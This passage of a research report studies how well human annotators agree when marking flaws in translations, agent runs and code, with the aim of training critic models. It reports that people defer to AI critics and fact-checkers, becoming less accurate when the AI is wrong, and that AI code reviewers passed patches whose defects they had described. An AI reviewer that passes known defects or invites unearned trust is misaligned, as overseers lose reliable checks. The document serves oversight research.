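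Annotators may disagree about misleading statements because such statements can be literally true, so annotators have to guess what a reader would conclude from them. Rarity is probably not the main reason. GPT-5.1, which Song and colleagues used as an automatic judge, marked 35 passages in these texts as misleading and only 53 as "other", yet the human annotators' alpha for the number of "other" errors per text was 0.71. The disagreement over misleading statements is a problem for training critics, because many of the flaws that matter most mislead the user.

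The hotel study had a similar category for information taken out of context, alongside "incorrect" and "non-checkable". When Schmidtová and colleagues required the type to match as well as the passage, F1 fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for shorter descriptions and from 0.34 to 0.20 for longer ones. This implies that about 37% and 59% of the overlapping marks had the same type. Random choice among the three types would produce a match at least a third of the time.

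Qian and colleagues used categories such as mistranslation, missing content and untranslated text, and their two annotators had a kappa of 0.51 for error type. One of them annotated 100 posts again two months later and had a kappa of 0.90 with their own earlier labels. If the other annotator was equally consistent, most of the disagreement came from the two applying the categories differently rather than from random slips.

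### Severity

Much of the disagreement behind the low WMT23 severity scores is about which passages to mark. We can estimate how often annotators chose the same severity once they had marked the same passage. Minor errors were more common than major ones, so the combined F1 for matching both passage and severity should lie between 0.33 (the F1 for minor errors) and 0.39 (midway between the F1s for minor and major errors). Dividing by 0.51, the F1 for any overlap, implies that annotators agreed on severity for about 65% to 76% of overlapping marks. The same calculation for the 70 language pairs gives 65% to 75%.

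These estimates are rough, because the published figures are averages over language pairs. They also make agreement look stronger than it is, because some of it would occur by chance. If two thirds of all marks are minor, two annotators who chose severities at random in that proportion would agree 56% of the time.

Annotators agreed more on major errors than minor ones in the WMT23 data, but more on minor errors across the 70 language pairs, so it is unclear which severity is harder to agree on. Minor errors were more common in both sets, so frequency alone doesn't explain the reversal. The 70-pair set used different annotators and a different annotation platform, and it included many pairs without English, where agreement was especially low.

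Qian and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.37 for severity. Their annotators disagreed most often about whether a translation had a minor error or none, and next most often about whether an error was major or critical. For example, Google Translate turned a phrase meaning "scared me to death" into "Scared the baby to death". One annotator called the error minor and the other major, because it was unclear how much the change from "me" to "the baby" weakened the fear in the original.

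The annotator who repeated the task was less consistent about severity, with a kappa of 0.76, than about presence or category. That is still about twice the kappa between the two annotators, so they probably had different standards.

Even professionals who do thousands of reviews differ in their standards. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), six trained raters per language pair marked errors with MQM. Each rater reviewed about 7,000 segments (roughly, sentences) translated from English into German, or about 10,000 from Chinese into English, split equally among the translation systems.

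Raters' average scores were within about 20% of the overall mean for German and 30% for Chinese. The harshest German rater gave 45% more penalty points per segment than the most lenient one (2.45 against 1.69), and the harshest Chinese rater gave 79% more (6.27 against 3.50).

Random slips would mostly cancel out over that many segments. The totals combine how many errors a rater reported with how severe the rater judged them, so we can't tell from them which of the two caused the gap. But the totals suggest that a critic trained mainly on one rater's work would learn that rater's strictness.

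Freitag and colleagues had also removed the "critical" level from their scale because they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. This avoids one source of disagreement, but a mildly confusing error and a dangerous one then get the same severity rating.

### Comparing critiques and comparing revisions

Annotators who compare two critiques face all of these judgements at once. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic by rewarding critiques that led another model to write a better answer. To test the critic, they had three PhD students compare its critiques with those of other models on 200 responses, which included summaries, mathematics and code. The students also compared the revised answers that a small language model had written from these critiques. They could declare ties.

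| Pair of annotators | Agreement on the better critique | Agreement on the better revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 63% | 79.5% |
| 1 and 3 | 58.5% | 73.5% |
| 2 and 3 | 61.5% | 77% |

These percentages are not corrected for chance. If every annotator had chosen wins, ties and losses at the overall rates that Yu and colleagues report, chance agreement would be about 38% for critiques and 36% for revisions. The averages in the table would then correspond to kappas of roughly 0.37 and 0.64.

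One plausible reason for the gap is that a critique can be better in one way and worse in another. Yu and colleagues asked evaluators why they preferred a critique, offering accuracy, thoroughness, clarity and constructive suggestions as options. Someone who values thoroughness may prefer a long critique that someone else rejects for one false complaint. A revised answer also has several qualities to weigh, but the annotator can judge it by how well it does the original task.

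Comparing revisions would therefore give a developer more consistent labels, but the labels would measure more than the quality of the critique, because a revision also depends on the model that writes it. That model may ignore a correct complaint or fix a flaw the critique never mentioned. Yu and colleagues found that the critiques people preferred did not always lead to the revisions they preferred.

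### Coding agents and other agents

Some studies of AI agents report much higher agreement than the translation studies do. Annotators in these studies review the record of an agent working through a task in many steps, such as editing files and running tests. In most of these studies, the annotators had help or answered a narrower question.

A rubric can help annotators agree. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents operating a computer had fully completed their tasks. They marked each rubric item as pass or fail, so they did not have to decide for themselves what counted as completing the task. Kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88 for the three agents tested.

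In other studies, annotators look at a run known to have failed and identify the step that caused the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.91 on tool-use tasks and 0.67 on coding tasks. The coding runs were about four times as long, averaging 120 steps. The annotators had a model's preliminary annotations to help them on both kinds of task.

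Annotators give one answer per run in this design, so they don't need to agree on a full list of errors. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors, or more than seven per run. Agents later repaired 62% of the errors that had not caused the failure. Agreement on the decisive step is weak evidence that people would agree on the other errors, which a critic reviewing unfinished work may also need to report.

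*CodeTracer* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 for the critical step in coding runs. Its annotators worked backwards from the output of a failed test, and they could consult a correct solution and run the code. Reviewers of new code often have neither a failed test nor a correct solution.

A model can also raise agreement by giving both annotators the same starting point. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), another study of coding agents, kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed and finalised them independently. When both accepted a draft label, they counted as agreeing even if the label was wrong. *AgentAsk* (2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 for types of error in messages between agents, after several rounds in which annotators checked each other's work and settled disagreements. That figure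 may reflect the consensus they reached more than their initial judgements.

Annotators find it hard to agree on categories even when the failure is known. On the coding runs in Qi and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.38 for the category of the critical error, compared with 0.67 for its location. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently annotated 536 failures in multi-agent systems. All three chose the same point of failure in 74% of cases, but exactly the same set of categories in only 52%. Agreement was lowest for repeated or stalled progress, with a kappa of 0.37, perhaps because it is hard to say when retrying becomes unproductive.

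*ATBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for unsafe behaviour. Three graduate students labelled 50 runs. On average, their labels matched the final, audited label 84.7% of the time for both the source of the risk and the type of harm, but only 67.3% of the time for how the agent had failed. The paper attributes the lower figure to failure categories that are closer in meaning.

Several recent studies sort such failures with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues developed from records of failed runs. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes 14 types of failure in MAST, divided into three groups: faults in the system's design, such as the lack of a stopping condition; breakdowns between agents, such as one ignoring what another has told it; and missing or incorrect checks of the results.

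The kappa of 0.77 that *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites for MAST measures agreement between a language model's labels and those of experts. It supports using that model as an annotator, but it does not measure how well two people agree. MAST also leaves out many failures that developers meet. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 50 randomly chosen problems from GitHub projects and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. These included problems with building and maintaining the systems, which MAST was not designed to cover. Annotators who had to use MAST anyway might agree on the nearest label even if none of them thought it fit.

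Annotators can disagree even on yes-or-no questions. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts checked 330 cases for particular failures in medical discussions between agents, and their average kappa was 0.76. Kappa was 0.88 for whether an incorrect consensus had suppressed a correct minority view, but 0.65 for whether deference to authority had distorted the reasoning. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents that had failed at a joint task had properly established the facts they shared, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.40.

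### Whether agreement falls from presence to category to severity

It would be convenient if agreement always fell in this order, because a developer could then collect the first judgement cheaply and spend more on the later ones. A few studies measured more than one judgement on the same outputs:

| Study and measure | Presence | Location | Category | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, kappa | 0.67 | – | 0.51 | 0.37 |
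| Klubička and colleagues, kappa | 0.64 | – | 0.51 | – |
| Qi and colleagues, coding runs, kappa | – | 0.67 | 0.38 | – |
| *Repair or Resample?*, all three agree | – | 74% | 52% | – |

There is fairly good evidence that annotators agree less on category than on presence or location, since the pattern holds in both translation and agent failures. Only Qian and colleagues measured agreement on presence, category and severity with the same statistic. Their severity figure also includes disagreements about presence, because they count "no error" as a severity level.

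Even with this overlap, kappa can be higher for severity than for presence. Suppose two annotators review 100 outputs, each flags 50, and 40 of those are the same. Kappa for presence is 0.60. If they use minor, major and critical equally often and agree on the severity of all 40 shared flags, kappa for the four labels, including "no error", is 0.70. It falls to 0.40 only if they disagree on the severity of half the shared flags. The drop from 0.67 to 0.37 in Qian and colleagues' study therefore suggests that the annotators disagreed about severity even on errors that both had found.

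The Apple figures don't establish whether annotators generally agree more on category or on severity. No category in the WMT23 data had an F1 above 0.37, so at most about 73% of overlapping marks could have had the same category, and probably far fewer did. The estimate for severity was 65% to 76%. Annotators chose from more than 20 categories but only two severities, which alone could make severity look easier to agree on. Adding a "critical" level or merging categories could reverse the result.

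Judging whether a flaw is present isn't always easy either, as the disputes over clean translations and "misleading" statements show. Agreement seems to depend at least as much on what annotators can check as on which of the three judgements they are asked to make. They agree fairly well on whether a date has the wrong format or an agent has met a rubric, but poorly on whether a true sentence would mislead someone.

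### From translation to code and research

Translation is useful evidence because MQM annotators, much like people who write critiques, search an output, mark passages, and decide what is wrong and how much it matters. Some causes of disagreement should carry over. A long program or research report also has many doubtful spots, so clean labels are likely to be unstable there too. Code reviewers can be as consistently strict or lenient as translators.

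The agreement figures for translation don't carry over to code. The source text settles most questions about a translation's meaning, and many translation errors sit in a particular word or phrase. Bugs are often harder to locate in one passage, so span F1 is a poorer guide to agreement about code. But a reviewer can run the code, and once someone supplies an input that makes it fail, there should be little dispute about whether a bug exists.

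Severity also means something different for code than for translation. In the MQM guidelines that Almaghout and colleagues used, a major error is one that may confuse or mislead the reader because the meaning has changed significantly. The severity of a bug depends on where the code will run and who can reach it. Two programmers could understand the "/safedir" function equally well and still rate its flaw differently if one imagines a private script and the other a public server.

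The agent studies are closer to code, but their agreement figures mostly concern runs that had already failed or questions with a fixed set of answers. They don't measure how closely two people's lists would match if both reviewed the same working program and wrote down everything wrong with it.

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, asked five experts in AI for chemistry to rate 30 answers from a drug-discovery assistant at AstraZeneca. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for whether an answer was complete, but between 0.12 and 0.27 for its relevance, its clarity and whether the assistant had stayed within its intended role. The experts could check completeness against notes on what each answer should include.

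The experts also had a written description of every rating, yet they interpreted some ratings very differently. The label "below target" meant that the assistant had done less than its role required. One expert gave it to 1 of the 30 answers, while another gave it to 13.

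## Telling missed flaws from differences of judgement

A developer can find out why two annotators' lists differ by showing each annotator the other's marks and asking for corrections. The annotator can keep a mark, move it, change its category or severity, delete it, or add a new one.

In the "/safedir" example, C would keep A's complaint about the startswith() check, which shows that C had missed the flaw. B would delete C's complaint about the error message, which shows that B and C disagree about what is worth reporting. An F1 score counts both missing complaints the same way.

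### What translators did with existing marks

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, ran this test at Google with professional translators who regularly mark errors using MQM. Eight reviewed Chinese-to-English translations and ten reviewed English-to-German translations, all of news texts from WMT23.

Three translators first marked each document independently. Then one of them, chosen at random, reviewed their own marks, while the other two reviewed each other's. Two of the three also corrected marks from automatic systems, one based on GPT-4 and the other on Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers didn't tell the translators where any of the marks came from.

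These are the results for every 100 existing marks:

| Whose marks the translator reviewed | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, Chinese–English | 81 | 8 | 11 | 30 |
| Their own, English–German | 83 | 6 | 10 | 41 |
| A colleague's, Chinese–English | 62 | 13 | 25 | 59 |
| A colleague's, English–German | 67 | 12 | 21 | 55 |
| A machine's, Chinese–English | 48 | 23 | 29 | 174 |
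| A machine's, English–German | 48 | 28 | 25 | 202 |

Suppose a reviewer receives a colleague's 100 marks on Chinese–English translations. The reviewer leaves 62 alone, changes 13, deletes 25 and adds 59. The final list has 62 + 13 + 59 = 134 marks, and 44% of them are new. For English–German, the list also grows from 100 marks to 134, and 41% are new. In both cases, the reviewer adds more than twice as many marks as they delete.

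Some of the deletions don't reflect a difference between two people. Translators deleted 10 or 11 out of every 100 of their own marks, while reviewers deleted 21 to 25 out of every 100 of a colleague's, so the colleague would probably have withdrawn nearly half of the marks that the reviewer deleted.

The results also suggest that roughly half of the disagreement in the WMT23 data comes from annotators missing flaws. When Almaghout and colleagues compared independent rounds of annotation, only about half of the marks in one round overlapped with a mark in another. Riley and colleagues' reviewers kept or changed 75% to 79% of a colleague's marks. If both figures held for the same documents, about 25 marks in every 100, or roughly half of those without a counterpart, would be ones that the second annotator did not make alone but accepted when shown them. This estimate is rough because it counts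 changed marks as accepted and treats every kept mark as real agreement.

The additions to the machines' marks look extreme mostly because the machines had marked so few errors. Translators working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many. After correction, every 100 machine marks had become about 245 for Chinese–English and 277 for English–German, close to the 270 or so that translators would have marked without help. A high rate of additions is therefore weak evidence about omissions if the first list was unusually short.

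### Why an added mark is not always a missed flaw

Riley and colleagues conclude that a main benefit of re-annotation is finding errors that the first pass missed. This is probably right, especially for the 30 to 41 marks that translators added to every 100 of their own, since a difference between two people's standards can't explain those. But additions can have other causes:

- The reviewer may be stricter, and mark an awkward phrase that the first annotator noticed and let pass.
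- The new mark may itself be spurious. Nobody reviewed the additions in this study.
- The reviewer may delete a mark and draw it again in a slightly different place, which counts as one deletion and one addition. This was the only way to move a mark in the interface that Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) used for *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*.
- The annotator's own standards may shift between passes.

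Shifts in an annotator's own standards can matter a lot. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) asked two professionals, one for German and one for Italian, to tag errors in descriptions of film scenes for blind audiences, and showed them some scenes twice. On average, only 53% to 56% of the tags an annotator gave on either pass were given on both. Kappa between passes was 0.56 to 0.72 for ungrammatical or awkward language but 0.04 for "contextual gap". An annotator who adds a complaint like "contextual gap" on a second pass may have noticed the same thing the first time and judged it differently.

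Riley and colleagues found that translators who hadn't seen each other's work agreed more after re-annotation, which suggests that the marks they added weren't mostly personal quibbles. They compared the translator who had reviewed their own marks with the two who had exchanged theirs. The character-level F1 between them rose from 0.31–0.32 to 0.36–0.37 for Chinese–English and from 0.32–0.35 to 0.38–0.39 for English–German. Longer lists overlap more by chance, which may explain part of the rise. But the translators' marks also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, from about 53% to 57% of the time for Chinese–English and from 57% to 65% for English–German.

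More time and better qualifications also lead annotators to mark far more errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had new groups mark errors in English–Russian translations from the 2024 WMT competition. The competition's own annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked 0.65 errors per segment. A better-qualified group using the same method took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. Expert translators using a more detailed method took over six minutes and marked 4.66.

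Stricter standards probably account for some of this increase. But the better-qualified group marked nearly eight times as many major errors as the competition's annotators (1.68 per segment against 0.22), and only about four times as many minor ones (1.66 against 0.43). That pattern is hard to explain if they were mainly adding quibbles, although they may also have rated severity more harshly.

The most direct way to classify an addition is to show it to the first annotator. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues did something similar in *VariErr NLI* (2024), though their task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense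 for its label.

The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it. In one pair, the first statement said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. An annotator had accepted that they could cost as much as $5, apparently confusing cents with dollars, but rejected this reasoning on the second look. If at least one annotator stood by a reason for a label, the researchers counted the label as a valid alternative.

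Annotators stood by 88.6% of their own reasons, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 82.8%. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed the labels that annotators no longer supported, so slips explained some, but far from all, of the disagreement. Alpha reached 0.69 for the labels that other annotators accepted, but part of that rise is automatic because a vote tends to remove minority views.

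The same procedure would work for flaws. After a delay, the developer would show the first annotator each addition, mixed with some of that annotator's own complaints, and ask whether it is correct and whether it belongs on the list. An annotator who answers yes to both questions missed the flaw, while one who agrees that the complaint is correct but wouldn't list it has a different threshold.

### Do reviewers just accept what they see?

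A tired or trusting reviewer could keep marks without checking them. Differences of judgement would then look like missed flaws, because the reviewer would seem to accept complaints they would have rejected after some thought.

Riley and colleagues tested for this by planting false errors in one document per language pair. In each segment, they picked one or two words that none of the three original translators had marked and labelled them as a major error in a random category. They mixed these with real marks from the translator who had marked the most errors in that document, which made the false ones less conspicuous.

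Reviewers kept 13% of the false errors in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. They deleted 82% and 71% respectively, and changed the rest. The researchers had expected them to keep almost none. Rates also varied widely between translators. The median translator kept 9% for Chinese–English and about 14% for English–German, but one English–German translator kept 79%. That translator's decision to keep a mark is very weak evidence that the mark is correct.

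These figures allow a rough correction to the main results. If Chinese–English reviewers delete only 82.3% of the marks they ought to reject, then they deleted 25.3 per 100 but ought to have deleted about 31 (25.3 / 0.823). For English–German, the corrected figure is about 30 (20.9 / 0.708). Reviewers would then be keeping about 5 to 9 marks per 100 out of deference. The true number is probably higher, because a colleague's mistakes are more plausible than random ones, but this estimate isn't enough to overturn the finding that reviewers accept most of a colleague's marks.

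Reviewers seem to have more trouble catching less blatant errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts check an AI system's scores for teaching videos, some of which the researchers had altered by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the four-point changes but only 29% of the two-point changes. The study was small, with 26 altered scores on 12 videos.

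The experts could also revise their own scores after seeing the system's, but they did so only 21% of the time when the system's score was false. They often noticed a problem but changed nothing. Developers should therefore ask reviewers for an explicit yes or no on every existing mark, since a reviewer may doubt a mark and still leave it alone.

### How to plant checks

The developer must first make sure that a planted complaint is false. Choosing a passage that nobody marked isn't enough when annotators miss as many flaws as these translators seem to have. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 false scores, because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score or because checking the score required knowledge from outside the video.

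The false complaint should also be plausible. A good one for the "/safedir" function would be that it opens "/safedir/../etc/passwd". Many programmers would believe this, but a reviewer can refute it in a minute by running the function. Complaints that a critic has reported and someone has refuted are also good candidates. False complaints should vary in severity and be few enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. Dong and colleagues changed at most three of the ten scores for each video.

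Reviewers who are shown existing marks may check those and stop looking for other flaws. A developer can test for this by leaving a known flaw unmarked. Zouhar and colleagues did this with translations in which an AI system had already marked errors. They garbled part of a sentence, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", and left that part unmarked. Annotators who saw the AI's marks caught the garbled part 71% of the time, compared with 56% for annotators who worked without them. The existing marks evidently didn't stop people from looking for more errors, at least when the errors were this obvious.

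Planted checks can affect how annotators treat the real marks. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, annotators accepted 84% of the AI system's marks in the document just before a check and 73% in the document just after it. It is best to use checks sparingly and to exclude the outputs that contain them from the agreement statistics and the training data. Riley and colleagues used their planted documents only as checks.

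Because annotators differ so much, the developer needs a result for each one, which takes many checks. If someone keeps 1 of 10 false complaints, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. If they keep 5 of 40, the interval runs from about 4% to 27%.

### Reviewing with a critic's help

A critic model can supply the complaints instead of a colleague. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise, a second contractor working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

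These figures don't show that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding missed flaws, because they cover different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these were presumably more likely to have one. The 6% covers "flawless" answers whether or not a critic would have objected to them. If CriticGPT had reported a problem in a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, contractors would have accepted a problem in 0.25 × 24% = 6% of the total, the same as without a critic. If it had reported a problem in half of them, the figure would be 12%.

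The 24% is still useful for deciding which clean labels to review again. A developer who rechecks an answer whenever a critic objects can expect to find a serious problem about one time in four, if the critic and the answers are similar to those that produced this figure. Some of these problems may reflect differences of judgement rather than missed flaws, since the second reviewer may have had stricter standards than the first.

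Saunders and colleagues made a fairer comparison because they did not choose summaries based on whether a critic objected to them. Annotators who could see up to eight suggestions from the critic found flaws in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for annotators without help. The average rating was also lower with help, at 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6.

Some of the extra flaws could have been spurious and accepted too readily, since annotators edited only 15% of the suggestions they used. On the deliberately misleading summaries, however, their writers accepted 71% of the critiques from assisted annotators, close to the 73% for unaided annotators. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 without assistance to 0.96 with it.

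Even so, the number of invalid critiques must have risen too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The critic's help therefore added roughly one invalid critique for every two valid ones. The largest increase was in minor flaws, and the unassisted annotators may have seen some of these and considered them too small to report.

Newer evidence suggests that people defer to AI quite heavily. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. They combined three people's answers to each question. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, unassisted people were right 36.7% of the time, but people who saw three candidate answers from the model were right only 20.6%. On questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when Gemini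 split the task into parts and suggested answers to many of them.

Overall accuracy barely changed in either case, because people did better on the questions the model got right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the problem. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison was observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole drop.

Deference also depends on what the reviewer sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed people different parts of an AI fact-checker's output on claims where the AI had low confidence. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict with either its reasoning and evidence or its confidence did worse than unassisted people. People who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did better than unassisted people when the AI was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong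 (64% against 62%).

A critic's complaint is itself a verdict, but a developer can hide the critic's confidence and severity rating and show a failing input or a quotation from the source instead. Planted checks are also worth repeating as annotators gain experience, because in a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped and the AI's full output made them less accurate.

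### Which pattern points to which remedy

The developer should look at the planted complaints first, because the other results are hard to interpret if annotators also keep false complaints. The remaining patterns depend partly on how the first annotator responds to the corrections.

| What happens | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers keep planted false complaints | Deference or haste | Ask for a yes or no with a reason for each complaint, and stop counting that person's keeps as agreement |
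| Reviewers add many complaints, and the first annotator accepts them | Omissions | Allow more time, add a second pass or provide a critic's suggestions |
| Reviewers add many complaints, and the first annotator calls them trivial | Different thresholds | Define which flaws are too small to list |
| Reviewers delete many complaints, and the first annotator withdraws them | Spurious flaws | Require evidence for each complaint, such as a failing input |
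| Reviewers delete many complaints, and the first annotator defends them | Different readings of the task, or a real dispute | Clarify the instructions, then adjudicate or record both views |
| Reviewers keep most complaints but change their category or severity | Unclear labels | Redefine or merge the labels |

If annotators disagree because they missed flaws, comparing how many marks they add to their own work and to a colleague's helps to decide who should do the second pass. Google's English–German translators added 41 marks per 100 to their own work and 55 to a colleague's, so asking the same person to look again would bring much of the benefit. The Chinese–English translators added 30 to their own work and 59 to a colleague's, which makes a second person more worthwhile.

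## Separating substantive flaws from nitpicks

Annotators have different thresholds for listing a flaw, so they need to know which flaws are too small to list. To decide whether a real flaw is only a nitpick, an annotator has to know what the output is for, work out what harm the flaw does, and decide how much harm is enough to make it worth listing. Annotation schemes settle some of these questions and leave the rest to the annotator.

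### Three schemes in use

The rating form that McAleese and colleagues gave OpenAI's contractors has separate questions about missed "clear and severe" problems, nitpicks and fake problems. The contractors also received instructions explaining each question, but the paper doesn't include a definition of a nitpick. Some flaws, such as real but only moderately serious bugs, fit none of the questions. Missing such a bug doesn't lower a critique's rating on the first question, and contractors may disagree about whether mentioning it is a nitpick.

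The contractors answered for each critique as a whole, so the form doesn't record which comments were nitpicks or how many there were. For the overall rating, they were told to favour critiques that are accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoid nitpicks, but these aims can conflict. McAleese and colleagues describe one critique that correctly explains a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that contains only two quibbles. The published guidance doesn't specify how many quibbles outweigh a missed bug, so each contractor has to decide.

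MQM gives a 5-point penalty for a major error, meaning one that may mislead the reader, and a 1-point penalty for most minor errors. Neither level is meant for nitpicks, so an annotator who notices a slightly awkward phrase has to decide whether it is awkward enough to mark as a minor error.

*CR-Bench-v2* sorts review comments by whether they identify the known bug (Bug Hit), make a valid point about anything else (Valid Suggestion) or do neither (Noise). Valid Suggestion therefore covers both a serious bug that nobody knew about and a remark about style. Noise mixes spurious flaws with true remarks that aren't worth making.

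| Complaint | OpenAI's form | MQM | CR-Bench-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and serious | counts against a critique that misses it | major, 5 points | Bug Hit or Valid Suggestion |
| True and moderate | no question covers it | major or minor | Bug Hit or Valid Suggestion |
| True but trivial | nitpick | minor, 1 point, or unmarked | Valid Suggestion or Noise |
| False | fake problem | no label | Noise |

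MQM annotators mark errors directly, so MQM has no label for a false complaint. An incorrect mark lowers the translation's score as much as a correct one.

The wording of the instructions can greatly affect whether a comment is labeled Valid Suggestion or Noise, at least when a model does the labeling. Under CR-Bench-v2's main instructions, automated judges should choose Noise only for comments that feel really annoying or unhelpful. With these instructions, GPT-5.4 rated 99% of one AI reviewer's comments useful (either Bug Hit or Valid Suggestion). When the researchers told it to be generous but left the three labels undefined, it rated only 35% of the same comments useful. The share of known bugs that it counted as found fell much less, from 31% to 24%.

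### A shared ranking with different cut-offs

Annotators can disagree about which flaws are nitpicks even if they agree about how serious each one is. Suppose two annotators, D and E, rank ten issues in the same order, from 1 (least severe) to 10. If D calls issues ranked 4 or higher substantive, and E only those ranked 7 or higher, they disagree about issues 4, 5 and 6.

| Severity | Number of issues | D | E |
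|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 | nitpick | nitpick |
| 4 to 6 | 3 | substantive | nitpick |
| 7 to 10 | 4 | substantive | substantive |

Annotators D and E agree on 7 of the 10 issues. D calls 70% of the issues substantive and E calls 40% substantive, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.44. D and E rank the issues in the same order, so the correlation between their rankings is 1.

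As with rare flaws, kappa can fall just because a newer model makes fewer serious mistakes, even if D and E keep the same standards. If ten issues from its outputs are five of severity 1 to 3, four of severity 4 to 6 and one above 6, D and E agree on 6 issues and kappa is 0.20.

A developer can remove this kind of disagreement by collecting rankings or ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. D and E would rank the complaints the same way, and the developer could set one threshold for both, for example at severity 5. Real annotators may use a rating scale differently, so it is safer to have them compare complaints about the same output. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate four critiques side by side, and noted that people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate tasks.

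This only works if the annotators share a ranking, which a developer can check from the direction of their disagreements. D calls substantive every issue that E does, plus three more, so whenever they disagree, D is the one who calls the issue substantive. Real annotators also make mistakes, but most of their disagreements should still go in the same direction. If D alone calls 30 issues substantive and E alone calls 2, the likely cause is different cut-offs. If the counts are 16 and 16, they probably disagree about which issues matter more.

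The invented reviews of the "/safedir" function fail this check. Annotator A listed the error message but not the read-only mode, and B did the opposite. No pair of cut-offs could produce that result if A and B ranked the two flaws in the same order.

### Agreement among expert developers

Experienced developers often disagree about which review comments are worth making. For CR-Bench-v2 (November 2026), two software engineers and a technical director independently sorted 60 comments from an AI reviewer into Bug Hit, Valid Suggestion and Noise. Pairwise agreement ranged from 48% to 75%, so all three gave the same label to at most 48% of the comments.

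These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement. If the developers had used the three labels equally often, they would have agreed a third of the time by chance, and the range would correspond to kappas of about 0.2 to 0.6. The range comes from only 60 comments by one AI reviewer, so it could easily be different elsewhere. Some of the disagreement may also be about whether a comment matched the known bug, rather than whether it was too minor to make.

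One of the comments warned that a change to Django, a Python web framework, used syntax that doesn't work in Python versions before 2.7. The comment was labeled Noise. It is correct about Python, but it matters only if the project still supports those versions. A developer who doesn't know whether it does could reasonably label the comment a Valid Suggestion.

### Disagreement about what the task required

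Whether a flaw matters often depends on what the task required, which can be harder to agree on than the flaw itself. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 Django patches, each written by an AI agent to resolve an issue (a written report of a problem or a request). The researchers labeled 55 of the patches wrong. Nearly all of these passed a benchmark's ordinary tests but failed stricter ones derived from the official fix.

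The models were instructed to reject a patch only if it missed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered, and to treat other remarks, such as those on style or complexity, as feedback. To reach a verdict, they therefore had to decide whether a patch's flaws were substantive.

Across 810 reviews, the models rejected a correct patch 27 times. Two other instances of Claude classified the main complaint in each of those 27 reviews, and a third settled their disagreements. They found that 24 of the complaints described a real defect, and in 18 cases the official fix had the same defect. Only one complaint described a defect that doesn't occur, and they couldn't verify the other two.

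The two coders agreed much less on whether a complaint went beyond the objective of the change. Before adjudication, their kappa on this question was 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.42. The final answer was yes for 17 of the 27 complaints. No person checked these codes, so the kappa is weak evidence of how often human annotators would disagree. But people would have to answer the same question from the same issue texts, which often don't make the answer clear.

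The models also accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of these reviews, they described the defect that made the patch wrong but passed the patch anyway, treating the defect as too small or outside the task.

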